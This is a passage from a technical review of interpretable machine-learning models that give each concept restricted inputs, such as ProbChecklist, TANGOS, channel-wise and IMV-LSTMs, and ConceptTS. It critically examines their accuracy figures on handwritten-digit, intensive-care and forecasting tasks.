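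Makhija and colleagues suggest approximations that sample only some of the combinations. An exact shortcut also exists, because the checklist needs only the number of concepts that hold and not which ones. Let q(j) be the probability that exactly j of the concepts considered so far hold. Adding a concept with probability p gives

new q(j) = q(j) × (1 − p) + q(j − 1) × p.

In the example, the first concept gives q(0) = 0.1 and q(1) = 0.9. Adding the second gives q(0) = 0.04, q(1) = 0.42 and q(2) = 0.54. Adding the third gives q(2) = 0.54 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.516 and q(3) = 0.54 × 0.2 = 0.108, which add up to the same 0.624. For 20 concepts, this takes about 230 steps instead of a table with 21 million entries. The limit of ten series comes from the way Makhija and colleagues programmed the calculation, so a checklist of focused models could use many more series.

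### A task with a known checklist

No hospital dataset comes with a true checklist, so Makhija and colleagues made a task that has one. Each example is a sequence of four images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The label is yes if at least three of four conditions hold: the first digit is even, the second is odd, the third is 4, 5 or 6, and the fourth is 6 or more. The label is yes for 20.4% of the sequences, so a rule that always answers no is right 79.6% of the time. A separate small convolutional network processed each of the four images in a sequence.

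With four concepts per image, ProbChecklist reached 96.8% accuracy and identified 93% of the positive sequences. Makhija and colleagues also tried two other heads on the same kind of separate extractors. Logistic regression reached 95.0%, and a small neural network reached 94.7%, though its results varied by several points between runs. The integer-programming method, which they applied to the outputs of a pretrained network, classified every sequence as negative.

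The number of concepts made a large difference, mostly through rounding:

| Concepts per image | Accuracy before rounding | Accuracy after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 72.6% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 96.7% |

With one concept per image, the finished checklist did worse than always answering no. The label depends on just one yes-or-no fact about each image, and this model had the correct threshold of 3. A network that can recognise digits could therefore represent the true rule exactly, even with restricted inputs and a counting head, so the failure must come from training and rounding. Makhija and colleagues instead conclude that a single concept cannot capture all the information in an image.

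Accuracy at different thresholds supports the same conclusion. With four concepts per image, the extractors could learn four copies of each true condition. Two true conditions would then give 8 checks and three would give 12, so any threshold from 9 to 12 would classify every example correctly. But accuracy was 97.2% with a threshold of 9 and only 81.4% with a threshold of 12.

This task cannot show that separate extractors are harmless in general. Its label depends on a count of facts, one from each image, so the extractors never need to combine information across images. The head also has the same form as the true rule.

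### Deaths and sepsis in intensive care

Hospital records are a harder test because nobody knows which measurements have to be combined. Here is how ProbChecklist did on all three tasks, next to a rule that always answers no:

| Task | Always "no" | ProbChecklist | Same extractors, neural-network head | Baseline with "all features" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 79.6% | 96.8% | 94.7% | not tested |
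| Death in hospital | about 75% | 77.6% | 76.1% | 80.0% |
| Sepsis from hourly series | about 63% | 63.7% | 63.5% | 67.2% |

The mortality records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients in Boston. The model's accuracy of 77.6% is 2.6 points better than always predicting survival. The test set had 2,048 patients, about 512 of whom died. With a recall of 0.25, the checklist flagged roughly 126 of them and missed the other 386. It also flagged about 70 survivors. Checklists that had one item per series and used only its average were between 73.7% and 75.5% accurate, so learning from the whole series helped a little.

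A different cut-off makes the model's warnings more useful but lowers its accuracy. When Makhija and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximise the F1 score, recall rose to 0.58 and accuracy fell to 71.5%, below the accuracy of always predicting survival. Neither figure shows how well the model ranks patients by risk, and they do not report the AUC, which measures this.

The same network trained with the ordinary loss for yes-or-no predictions reached 76.4% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for the checklist loss. The checklist therefore made little difference to accuracy.

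For sepsis, the model used ten one-dimensional convolutional networks, one for each series, with three concepts per network. Its accuracy was 63.7%, compared with 63.5% for the matching baseline, a difference of less than one patient in each test set of 256. Makhija and colleagues state that nearly 37% of the patients had sepsis, so always answering no would be right about 63% of the time. The model's recall and specificity (the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly clears) imply that closer to 40% had sepsis, which would lower that rate to about 60%. Either way, the model's gain over always answering no is small. In a simpler version of the task, with ten summary numbers in place of the series, ProbChecklist reached 62.6%, no better than always answering no.

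Makhija and colleagues raised the share of positive cases in both datasets to make training easier. In the original sepsis data, only 8% of patients were positive. If the model's recall of 0.35 and specificity of 0.82 stayed the same at that rate, about 15% of the patients it flagged would have sepsis, compared with 61% in the test.

### Whether separate extractors cost accuracy

In the last column of the table, the baselines with "all features" did better than ProbChecklist on both clinical tasks, which seems to show that restriction reduces performance. Makhija and colleagues never define "all features". It probably means that those baselines received every available series rather than just the ten selected ones, but it could also mean that one network read all the series together.

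Whatever it means, the figures do not support the comparison. Accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the shares of positive and negative cases. Anyone who knows all three numbers can therefore work out the share of positives. For the mortality baseline with "all features", recall was 0.129, specificity 0.962 and accuracy 0.800, so with a share s of deaths

0.129 × s + 0.962 × (1 − s) = 0.800,

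which gives s = 0.19. The other mortality results imply 0.25, as they should. On data with 19% deaths, always predicting survival is right about 81% of the time, so this baseline did slightly worse than a constant answer. The same calculation for sepsis gives 29% positives and a constant-answer rate of about 71%, again higher than the baseline's 67.2%. The apparent gain from using all features probably reflects an easier mix of patients.

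The other baselines don't isolate the effect of the restriction either, because they use the same separate extractors as ProbChecklist and differ only in the head and the training objective. They show that replacing a free head with a count did not hurt performance on these tasks. Measuring the effect of separate inputs would require training a single network that reads all ten series and outputs twenty concepts, with the same checklist, patients and loss. Makhija and colleagues do not report this comparison, so their results do not show whether separating inputs such as heart rate and blood pressure lowers the hospital model's accuracy, or raises it because smaller extractors overfit less.

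### Two concepts from the same image

Makhija and colleagues used gradient maps, which are saliency maps for single concepts, to see what each concept detected within its image. When they trained two concepts on the second digit, the maps were almost identical. The same happened with two concepts from the diastolic blood pressure record, and they found those concepts very hard to explain.

They took the near-identical maps as a sign of redundancy, but concepts can respond to the same inputs and still differ. "Average heart rate above 90" and "average heart rate above 110" have gradients in the same direction, yet together they sort patients into three groups. A counting head needs such concepts to build a graded scale. In the comparison of two digits, for example, nine cut-offs per digit gave a perfect checklist. Even an exact duplicate is useful, because it lets one series count twice. The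 near-identical maps are a problem because they do not help a reader tell the concepts apart.

Makhija and colleagues therefore added the penalties of TANGOS to the training objective. For each training example x, let a1 be the list of gradients of the first concept with respect to the input features, and a2 the list for the second. The sparsity term is the sum of the absolute values in each list, averaged over concepts and examples. The correlation term is the cosine similarity of the two lists, averaged over pairs of concepts and examples:

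similarity = |a1 · a2| / (length of a1 × length of a2)

Here a1 · a2 is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. If the gradients on three pixels are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), the absolute values in each list sum to 3, and the similarity is (2 + 2) / 5 = 0.8. For (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), the sums are still 3 but the similarity is 0. The weights λ1 and λ2 set how much the sparsity and correlation terms count relative to prediction error.

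Absolute values matter in the sparsity term because a squared penalty barely falls when an already small gradient shrinks further, so a network can keep many weak dependencies. With absolute values, shrinking a gradient by a given amount lowers the penalty equally whether the gradient is small or large, so training tends to remove features that contribute little. In the correlation term, Jeffares and colleagues, who devised TANGOS, use absolute values so that opposite gradients count as overlap too. The version that Makhija and colleagues print omits them, so a concept and its exact opposite would get the lowest possible penalty, although both depend on the same pixels.

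A concept can depend on all its inputs even if its gradient is sparse for every patient. For example, if a unit outputs the largest of ten numbers, nine of its ten gradients are zero for any one patient (ties aside), but the number that affects the output changes from patient to patient. The unit counts as highly specialised under the penalty, even though it can use all ten features. In the hospital model, the penalty therefore only encourages a concept to use a few hours of its series for any one patient.

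### What the penalty made readable, and its price

At the strongest setting, the maps for the second digit did separate, with one concept responding to the upper half of the image and the other to the centre. Makhija and colleagues describe the first, which held for 5, 7, 8 and 9, as a horizontal line or slight curve near the top, and the second, which held for 4, 5, 7 and 9, as a vertical line. The two concepts held together only for 5, 7 and 9, which are odd, as the true rule requires.

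This reading comes from seven images, none of which showed a 1 or a 3, two of the five odd digits. If the description of the first concept is right, that concept should fail for a plain 1, which has a vertical line but no horizontal one. The two concepts also differ from the condition the designers had in mind, which is that the digit is odd. The model used a combination of two kinds of stroke as a visual substitute for oddness.

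For the hospital records, the descriptions are looser. With the penalty, one heart-rate concept depended mostly on hours 11 to 16. It held when the rate was steady or fluctuated slightly in that period and did not hold when there was a sudden peak. A concept from the white cell count depended on hours 3 to 8 and held when the count rose and then fell. Makhija and colleagues based these descriptions on the curves of eight patients. They do not report testing whether clinicians can use the descriptions to predict if a concept holds for new patients.

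On the digits they measured how accuracy changed with the strength of the penalties:

| Sparsity weight λ1 | Correlation weight λ2 | Accuracy, two concepts per image | Accuracy, four concepts per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 92.9% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 79.3% | 78.9% |

The strongest setting, which gave the readable maps, lowered accuracy to about 79.6%, the score from always answering no. The smaller drops may be due to chance, since the unpenalised model with two concepts averaged 92.8% over several runs in another of the paper's experiments.

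At the strongest setting, the model with two concepts per image still found 98% of the positive sequences. Nearly all its errors were false alarms. It labelled about 41% of the sequences positive, and fewer than half of those labels were right. A higher threshold might have removed some of the false alarms, but the table does not show whether Makhija and colleagues retuned the threshold for each setting.

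Accuracy was more sensitive to the sparsity weight than to the correlation weight. One likely reason is that a checklist gives every concept the same weight. In an ordinary network, a later layer can multiply a unit's output by a large weight, so a unit with small gradients can still have a large effect. In a checklist, if the sparsity penalty makes a concept's probability vary less between inputs, nothing later in the model can restore the contrast between yes and no.

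### TANGOS as a way to improve predictions

Jeffares and colleagues found that the penalties improved predictions. They proposed TANGOS as a regulariser, an addition to training that helps a model do better on new data by discouraging overly complicated solutions. They trained networks with two hidden layers on 20 public tables of at most 1,000 rows each, and compared TANGOS with six common regularisers and with no regulariser. TANGOS had the lowest error on 10 tables and the second lowest on 6. Its improvement over the strongest competitor, a penalty on squared weights, was statistically significant both for predicting numbers and for predicting classes.

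Their explanation treats the last layer of units as a committee that predicts by adding up its members' weighted votes. If the weights add up to 1, the committee's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their votes. Suppose two members with equal weights predict 4 and 8 and the true value is 7. The committee predicts 6, so its squared error is 1. The members' squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. Each vote differs from 6 by 2, so the spread, which is the average squared difference, is 4. Subtracting 4 from 5 gives the same error of 1. Units that depend on different features tend to make different mistakes, which increases the spread.

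Jeffares and colleagues checked this on temperature forecasts for South Korea. The squared-weight penalty and dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, reduced the error of the individual units but made their gradients more alike. TANGOS made the gradients less alike and increased the spread.

They also tested the two terms separately on six of the tables, and using both gave the lowest error on five. Compared with the unpenalised network, the correlation term alone lowered the error on all six, while the sparsity term alone raised it on two. On a table of credit applications, the error fell from 0.463 to 0.447 with sparsity alone, to 0.370 with correlation alone and to 0.363 with both. Most of the benefit there came from making units differ. The hospital model's separate networks already do much of this by giving different series to different extractors.

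TANGOS helped less when the starting model was stronger. On a table of about 84,000 rows, it raised the accuracy of a tuned transformer from 72.0% to 72.7%, which only matched CatBoost, a method built from decision trees. On a table of more than 400,000 rows, a plain network still did better with TANGOS than with the squared-weight penalty.

Jeffares and colleagues give one demonstration of interpretability, using handwritten digits. They trained a convolutional network whose last hidden layer had ten units. The units' gradient maps overlapped heavily without TANGOS, but were sparser and overlapped little with it. One unit gave large positive values for digits with a closed loop at the lower left and large negative values for digits with an open one. Its final-layer weights were consistent with this reading, since a positive value raised the scores for 0, 2, 6 and 8 and lowered those for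 3, 5 and 9. Jeffares and colleagues list interpretability among the uses that still need work.

### Remaining limits and neighbouring work

Makhija and colleagues say the main limits of ProbChecklist are its exponential memory use and the interpretability of its learned concepts. Identifying a concept in images or time series, they write, depends largely on visual inspection and expert knowledge. They found text easier because words already have meanings. They also warn that such models can fall into reasoning shortcuts. In small synthetic examples, they replaced single concepts with decision trees.

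As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an extension of ProbChecklist, but others have worked on the same difficulties. *Deep probabilistic logic programming for diagnostic reasoning from incomplete information* (2026) uses the same kind of logic to detect strokes. Its model has one rule for every full combination of symptoms, so the number of combinations grows in the same way. To test whether fewer rules would be enough, the paper uses a second program that learns a smaller set from the full model's probabilities. ProbChecklist would not need this compression, because its rule is already a count.

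Labels are one way to fix what each concept means. *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (2025) trains a network to predict the probability of each labelled concept, rounds the probabilities to yes or no, and combines the results with learned logical rules. The rounding limits how much extra information a concept can carry. However, the network receives the whole image for every concept, so no concept is guaranteed to correspond to a particular location in the image.

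A second way is to write the concepts in words from the start. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), language models assemble a checklist from yes-or-no rules about a patient's data, with one point for each rule that holds. Before a rule can enter the checklist, a language model judges whether the rule's direction of risk makes clinical sense, its cut-off is physiologically reasonable and staff could apply it at the bedside. These rules have known meanings as well as known inputs, but like the items of Zhang and colleagues, they can use only patterns that a person or a model has put into words.

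## One model for each clinical time series

It is unclear from the hospital checklist's results whether separate extractors reduce accuracy. Other researchers have compared separate and joint processing more directly, in intensive care and in forecasting. Their designs first mix the variables at different points in the model, and the guarantee about a concept's inputs holds only up to that point.

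### Summaries of one variable at a time

*Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data* (Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that applies simple summary functions to one variable at a time and passes the results to a logistic regression, so the variables first mix in the final weighted sum. Writers on focused models sometimes cite the paper as an example of a separate LSTM for each input, but its only LSTM is an unrestricted one used for comparison.

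The data came from MIMIC-III and covered the first 24 hours in intensive care for 11,035 patients, 15% of whom died in hospital. For each of 28 variables, the model computes twelve summaries (336 in total), such as the mean, the variance, the slope of a fitted line, how often staff took the measurement, and the share of time spent above or below a threshold. The regression also receives 65 other inputs, including the patient's age, the type of admission and each variable's value at hour 24.

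People chose the form of each summary, but training sets the threshold and the number of hours to look back. Let T be the hour of prediction, 24, and C the length of the window. A strict window gives hour t a weight of 1 if t is greater than T − C, and 0 otherwise. Like a checklist's count, such a window rarely responds to a small change, so training cannot adjust C. Johnson and colleagues therefore use

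weight of hour t = σ((t − T + C) / τ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and τ controls how steeply. They set τ to 0.1. With a six-hour window, hour 17 gets a weight of 0.00005, hour 18 gets 0.5 and hour 19 gets 0.99995. The window is almost strict, but small changes in C now change the weights near its edge. The thresholds work the same way, using the distance between the measurement and the threshold instead of the distance in time.

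Training can easily get stuck with a sigmoid this steep when the edge falls halfway between two hours. If C is 6.5, for example, the weight of the nearest hour responds about 38 times less to a change in C than it does when C is 6. This may be why some of the learned windows depended on their starting values. Because of that dependence, Johnson and colleagues recommended choosing the starting values from clinical knowledge.

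They compared the summaries with other models on the same patients, averaging over five divisions into training and test sets:

| Model | Test AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the values at hour 24 | 0.863 |
| Logistic regression on all hourly values | 0.867 |
| Logistic regression on summaries of the full 24 hours | 0.882 |
| Logistic regression on summaries with learned windows | 0.887 |
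| LSTM on all hourly values | 0.900 |

The LSTM could combine variables in any way, but its lead over the summaries is only 0.013, less than its standard error of 0.022. Interactions between variables therefore either mattered little for this prediction or were too hard to learn from so few patients. Most of the improvement over the raw values came from the summaries. Learning the windows added 0.005, about one standard error.

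People chose the form of each summary, so its meaning is known as well as its inputs. One of the most influential summaries is how long a patient's Glasgow Coma Scale score was below 6.08 between hour 7 and hour 24. Low scores indicate deep coma. The scale runs from 3 to 15 in whole points, so a score below 6.08 means a score of 6 or less.

The summary's weight in the regression is harder to interpret. The summary is a proportion between 0 and 1, and its coefficient is 3.37. Going from no such hours to only such hours would multiply the odds of death by e^3.37, or about 29, if every other input stayed the same. But the regression also uses the mean coma score over hours 5 to 24 and the score at hour 24, which would fall at the same time. A clinician therefore has to consider the three coefficients together, even though each belongs to a clearly defined quantity. Johnson and colleagues compared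 the main summaries with the medical literature and found most of them sensible. They left a user study for future work.

### A separate LSTM for each variable, then a shared one

A model that learns its own summaries can use patterns that nobody thought to define. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2019), in *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data*, proposed a "channel-wise LSTM" that learns a separate summary of each variable. They tested it on a public benchmark they built from 42,276 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, with 17 variables and four prediction tasks.

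Each variable has its own bidirectional LSTM, which is a pair of LSTMs that process the series forwards and backwards. At each hour, the pair receives the variable's value and a marker for whether staff measured it or the computer filled it in. Missing values are replaced by the variable's own previous value or by a fixed normal value, so the filling adds no information from other variables. Then the states of all 17 pairs at hour t, written u(t), enter a shared LSTM:

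h(t) = LSTM(u(t), h(t − 1)).

The inputs are therefore restricted only in the first layer. A heart-rate state depends on heart rate alone, but h(t) mixes all the variables from the first hour onwards, and the model predicts from h(t). In focused-model terms, the shared LSTM is the head, and it is much too complex for a person to follow. Replacing it with a count would give something close to the hospital checklist.

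Harutyunyan and colleagues used separate LSTMs to improve predictions, not to explain them. They reasoned that an LSTM for a single variable can easily store something like the highest heart rate so far, whereas a standard LSTM would first have to learn to ignore the other sixteen variables by setting most of the relevant weights to nearly zero. Separate LSTMs also make it obvious which marker belongs to which variable.

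*Memory-Gated Recurrent Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reprints the scores below from the benchmark. Kappa measures how well the predicted and actual classes agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Task | Measure | Standard LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, from the first 48 hours | AUC | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Death within the next 24 hours | AUC | 0.892 | 0.906 |
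| Remaining length of stay, in ten classes | Kappa | 0.438 | 0.442 |
| Presence of each of 25 conditions | Average AUC | 0.770 | 0.776 |

The channel-wise model did better on every task, though by small margins. Harutyunyan and colleagues call a difference significant if the same model scores higher on more than 95% of random resamples of the test set, and all four differences meet that standard. The test accounts for chance in which patients are in the test set but not for chance in training, so the differences might be larger or smaller if both networks were retrained from different starting weights.

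When the networks predicted length of stay directly in hours instead of choosing a class, the standard LSTM had the higher kappa, 0.433 against 0.424, but the channel-wise LSTM had a slightly lower average error, 94.3 hours against 94.7. When training also corrected the prediction at every hour instead of only at the last, the channel-wise model again had the higher kappa, 0.426 against 0.413.

The models also differ in ways besides the separation of inputs. The channel-wise model has an additional layer, and on some tasks it processes each series in both directions. Zhang, Wu and colleagues partly addressed this problem in a simulation by giving the competing networks equal numbers of weights. The task was to predict the product of two related series, which required information about both. They could calculate the lowest error that any model could reach. The error of a standard LSTM was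 2.9% above this minimum, and that of a channel-wise LSTM with a separate first layer for every input was 1.3% above it.

Separate processing thus helped even on a task built around an interaction, because the shared layer could still combine the series afterwards. Models without such a layer may not benefit. Zhang, Wu and colleagues' own design, which also gives each group of variables a separate memory before a joint one, came within 1.1% of the lowest possible error.

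The 2019 scores are now mainly a reference point, since Zhang, Wu and colleagues had improved on them by 2020. The four tasks are still in use. *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* (2026) applies them to patients grouped by region to study how well models transfer.

### One row of the state for each variable

Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019), in *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, tried to keep the variables apart until the final prediction. In their network, the IMV-LSTM, the state is a table with one row for each variable. Write x[n] for the new measurement of variable n and h[n] for its row of the state. At each time step, the network first computes a candidate update j[n] from the old row and the new measurement:

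j[n] = tanh(W[n] h[n] + U[n] x[n] + b[n]).

W[n], U[n] and b[n] are weights that belong to variable n, and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The network then updates a memory c[n] and uses it to compute the new row:

new c[n] = f[n] × c[n] + i[n] × j[n]
new h[n] = o[n] × tanh(new c[n])

Here f[n], i[n] and o[n] are an LSTM's usual three gates. Guo and colleagues built two versions that differ in what these gates depend on.

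In the IMV-Tensor version, the gates for row n depend only on h[n] and x[n], so every term in the update belongs to variable n. Row n contains information about variable n alone at the first step, and so at every later step. IMV-Tensor is therefore a set of parallel LSTMs, one for each variable.

In IMV-Full, the gates depend on the measurements and state rows of all the variables. Suppose two patients have identical heart rates, but one has a normal temperature and the other has a fever. For both, the heart-rate memory is 0.8, the candidate is 0.5 and the gate i is 0.5. If the gate f is 0.9 for the patient with a normal temperature, the new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.97. If it is 0.2 for the patient with a fever, the new memory is 0.41. The heart-rate row can therefore carry information about temperature, so IMV-Full does not guarantee that a row depends only on its own variable.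 Guo and colleagues argue that the gates still keep the variables organised because they only scale the contents of a row.

Both versions make a separate forecast m[n] from each row and combine the forecasts in a weighted average. In IMV-Tensor, each row also yields a positive score w[n], and the final prediction is

y = (w[1] m[1] + … + w[N] m[N]) / (w[1] + … + w[N]).

Here the variables mix for the first time. A change in temperature can now alter how much the heart-rate forecast counts, which a plain sum would not allow. However, the denominator is always positive, so y exceeds a cut-off t exactly when

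w[1] (m[1] − t) + … + w[N] (m[N] − t) > 0.

Each term on the left depends on a single variable. IMV-Tensor therefore gives a yes-or-no answer by applying a threshold to an additive score, and it has the same limit as a checklist on tasks such as deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd. IMV-Full does not have this limit because its gates can combine the digits.

On real data, the more restricted version did slightly better. The table shows the typical size of the errors (root mean squared error), averaged over five training runs:

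| Forecast | Best other method | IMV-Full | IMV-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-particle pollution in Beijing | 25.28 | 24.47 | 24.29 |
| Output of a solar power plant | 163.29 | 157.32 | 156.32 |
| Indoor temperature | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.009 |

For Beijing, the difference between the two versions is smaller than the standard errors. It is clearer on the other two tasks, though less than 1% for the solar plant. Because the versions differ only in their gates, comparing them is a cleaner test of separation than the benchmark comparison in intensive care. Part of the explanation may be that IMV-Tensor has fewer weights, which reduces the variance of what it learns from limited data. With ten variables and 100 units, an IMV-Tensor layer has 4,800 weights, compared with 44,400 in a standard LSTM layer.

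Guo and colleagues also used the scores to rank the variables by importance. To check the ranking, they retrained IMV-Tensor on only the top half of the variables. The error was 24.12 for Beijing and 157.64 for the solar plant, about the same as with all the variables. When they instead selected variables by simple correlation with the target, the errors were 24.84 and 161.98. The ranking therefore identified a sufficient set of variables, but a low rank doesn't mean that a variable is irrelevant. In Beijing, air pressure and dew point are related to pollution and to each other, but the network gave high importance to pressure and not to dew point.

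### Separate modules outside medicine

In *FocusLearn*, Su, Kloukinas and d'Avila Garcez (2023) claim that a network built from one module per feature can match unrestricted networks on time series. An LSTM with an attention layer first learns a weight for each feature in order to choose the ten most useful. Each chosen feature then gets its own small network, and the prediction is a constant plus the sum of the ten outputs. The LSTM and attention layer are used only in training, so plotting each small network's output against its feature describes the finished model completely.

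Each module uses a single number, which is even less than the series used by each module of the hospital checklist. In predicting hearing-aid use, for instance, the use at two successive time steps counts as two features. The table gives the results for all four tasks. WAPE is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the true values, so lower is better. A neural additive model is an earlier design that also adds up the outputs of one small network per feature, but uses all the features.

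| Task | Measure | FocusLearn | Neural additive model | XGBoost | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution in Beijing | WAPE | 0.164 | 0.421 | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Hearing-aid use | WAPE | 0.081 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.067 |
| Eyes open or closed, from brain signals | Accuracy | 82.0% | 54.3% | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| Rain the next day in Australia | Accuracy | 85.2% | 81.7% | 84.7% | 84.2% |

FocusLearn did about as well as the LSTM on pollution and rain and worse on hearing-aid use. Its large lead on brain signals is weak evidence about the effect of restricting inputs, because the LSTM there had an AUC of 0.5 and so had learned nothing. That LSTM's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 0.733, about 20 to 90 times the rate for the LSTMs on the other tasks. Training often breaks down with steps that large.

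FocusLearn's design also doesn't easily explain its lead over the neural additive model. Both models are sums of one-feature functions, and the additive model has all of FocusLearn's features and more, so it could represent any function that FocusLearn can. Its worse results must come from how it was trained. The same applies to a test in which Su and colleagues let FocusLearn use all 21 weather features. They report that accuracy with ten features was more than double the accuracy with 21, which means accuracy with 21 was below 43%. Always predicting no rain would do better, at about 79%. Eleven unnecessary features shouldn't reduce a properly trained network's accuracy that much. FocusLearn shows that one-feature modules can be competitive on some tasks, but its comparisons are too uneven to establish that such modules generally match unrestricted networks.

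### Forecasting each series on its own

Forecasting research has more evidence on a stricter kind of separation, in which a "channel-independent" model predicts each series from only that series' own past, with no head to combine them. Zhang, Wu and colleagues recount that Chakraborty and colleagues compared separate networks with a joint one in 1992 and found that the joint network forecast better. Three decades later, several studies found the opposite. PatchTST (Nie and colleagues, 2023) cuts each series into short stretches and applies the same transformer to every series separately, and its forecasts were among the best at the time.

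Han, Ye and Zhan (2023) systematically compared the two ways of training in *The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off*. Separate processing usually performed better by a significant margin. They concluded that models that mix the series have higher capacity but are less robust when the data change over time. For example, a network trained in winter might learn that electricity demand rises as temperature falls, and so predict poorly in a hot summer. A network that uses only past demand cannot make this mistake. They also devised a regularised way of training mixed models that can outperform separate processing, so the weakness of mixed models comes partly from how they were trained.

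Forecasting each series separately also gives PatchTST more training examples, an advantage unrelated to restricting inputs. PatchTST uses the same weights for every series, so with twenty series it has twenty times as many examples to learn from. The hospital checklist does not have this advantage, because each of its ten networks has its own weights and learns from one series.

Separate processing still performs better on many datasets in recent comparisons. *Hyperbolic Time Series Forecasting with Learnable Decomposition and Manifold Dynamics* (2026) compares separate and mixed versions of one model on solar power and on air quality at two sites. Across four forecast horizons and two ways of producing the forecast, the separate version had the lower error in 20 of 24 comparisons. All four exceptions were air-quality forecasts at the two longest horizons, 336 and 720 steps. At one site,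 the mixed version's error at 720 steps was 0.689, against 0.717 for the separate version.

Mixing should help when one series contains information about another's future. The survey *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (2026) gives as examples traffic at connected locations and weather variables that influence one another. How much it helps depends on the data. TSMixer, a model from 2023, gained little from mixing on the usual long-range benchmarks but more on a dataset of retail demand, as Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*.

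Other series may hold useful information even when adding them brings no gain, because a model may fail to use it. Choi and colleagues tested this with five recent forecasting models that accept several series at once and had already been trained on other data, without adjusting them. In one test, the target was an exact copy of another series, delayed by 8 or 16 steps, and the models had to forecast the next 8 steps, so the other series' past already contained the correct values. Only Chronos-2 improved strongly when given that past as well as the target's own. The other four hardly improved. A sparse linear regression, fitted to the same history, predicted the copy almost perfectly.

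Irrelevant or redundant series also made some models less accurate. TiRex-2's error rose as soon as the researchers added one irrelevant series, and Chronos-2's error rose steadily as they added exact duplicates of a useful one. This loss of accuracy is avoidable, since TimesFM-3 was almost unaffected by irrelevant series and still benefited from informative ones. The 2023 finding that processing each series separately usually works better therefore describes the models and datasets of that time. By late 2026, leading forecasting models accept several series, but they vary in how well they use them.

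These results are only indirect evidence for clinical prediction. Past electricity demand is often the best predictor of tomorrow's demand, so a forecasting model can ignore everything else. A patient's death is not the continuation of any one series, so a model that predicts it has to combine heart rate, blood pressure and the other series at some point. The forecasting studies support separate early processing when relationships between variables are unstable, for instance when they differ between hospitals, but they do not show that a simple head is enough to combine the results.

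### Forecasts through named concepts

*ConceptTS* (Jiang, Chen and Liu, August 2026) measured how much accuracy a forecasting model loses when it has to predict through concepts. The task was to forecast fine-particle pollution at monitoring stations in Beijing. A language model proposes concepts such as "is the sub-window cold?", each with a short program that labels the training data. For this concept, the program compares the average temperature with a threshold. A neural network learns to predict the labels, and a second network turns the predicted concepts into a forecast.

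The forecasting network also receives a small set of numbers that bypass the concepts. A penalty discourages it from using them. Jiang and colleagues trained the model with three strengths of the penalty and measured the average error (in micrograms per cubic metre) with and without the bypass:

| Penalty on the bypass | Error of the full model | Error with concepts only | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|
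| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 | 161% |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 | 38.3% |
| 1.0 | 15.35 | 15.43 | 0.5% |

The increase in the last column shows how much each trained model relies on the bypass. It overstates how much worse forecasts get when they use only concepts, because a model that has learned to depend on the bypass does badly when it is removed. Comparing the best full model (12.71) with the best concept-only forecast (15.43) gives a fairer estimate, an increase of 21%.

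The paper's comparison with other methods uses the weakest penalty. ConceptTS had an error of 12.71, only 3% worse than XGBoost (12.34), the best competitor at that station. But this version's error more than doubles without the bypass. The forecast that goes almost entirely through concepts is 25% worse than XGBoost. In these tests, all the methods also received the actual weather and the other pollutants for the hours they were forecasting. With only past data, ConceptTS had an error of 55.59, and the best competitor was about 1% better.

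Jiang and colleagues had seen a similar bypass in ProtoTS, an earlier forecaster that explains its predictions by their similarity to learned typical cases. In their experiments, the average similarity scores of its twelve basic cases were all close to one twelfth, so the scores explained very little. Most of the information about the input reached the forecast through a separate multiplier.

Jiang and colleagues also replaced the predicted concepts of a trained ConceptTS model with other values. Reversing every label raised the error from 15.4 to 99.7, which confirms that the forecast depends on the concepts. Surprisingly, inserting the correct labels also raised the error, from 15.4 to 23.3. They suggest that the predicted probabilities also express degree, such as "very cold" rather than "slightly cold", which a yes-or-no label leaves out.

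The probabilities could carry other information too, because the inputs of these concepts are not restricted. Every concept for a given period is computed from the same summary of all the variables. The labels for the low-wind concept may come from wind speed alone, for example, but the network that predicts it can also use pollutant levels. The 21% loss in performance therefore comes from forecasting through named concepts, and it could be larger or smaller if their inputs were also restricted.

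A simple way to add that restriction would be to run the labelling programs directly instead of training a network to imitate them. Each concept would then have known inputs and a known meaning. Inserting the correct labels does the same thing, except that the forecasting network had learned to work with probabilities. Retraining it on the labels might recover some of the lost accuracy, but it could not recover the degree of cold, which a yes-or-no label discards. The summaries of Johnson and colleagues keep that information because they are quantities, such as a mean temperature or the number of hours below a threshold.

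## Image classifiers that read one small patch at a time

Hospital records and weather data are already divided into variables, so a designer can give each variable its own network. An image is divided only into pixels, which mean little individually, so the designer has to choose regions. Using a separate network for each fixed region works only if the same part of the object always appears in the same place. The alternative is to apply one network to every small patch and average the results, which doesn't require the objects to be aligned.

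### Fixed regions of aligned images

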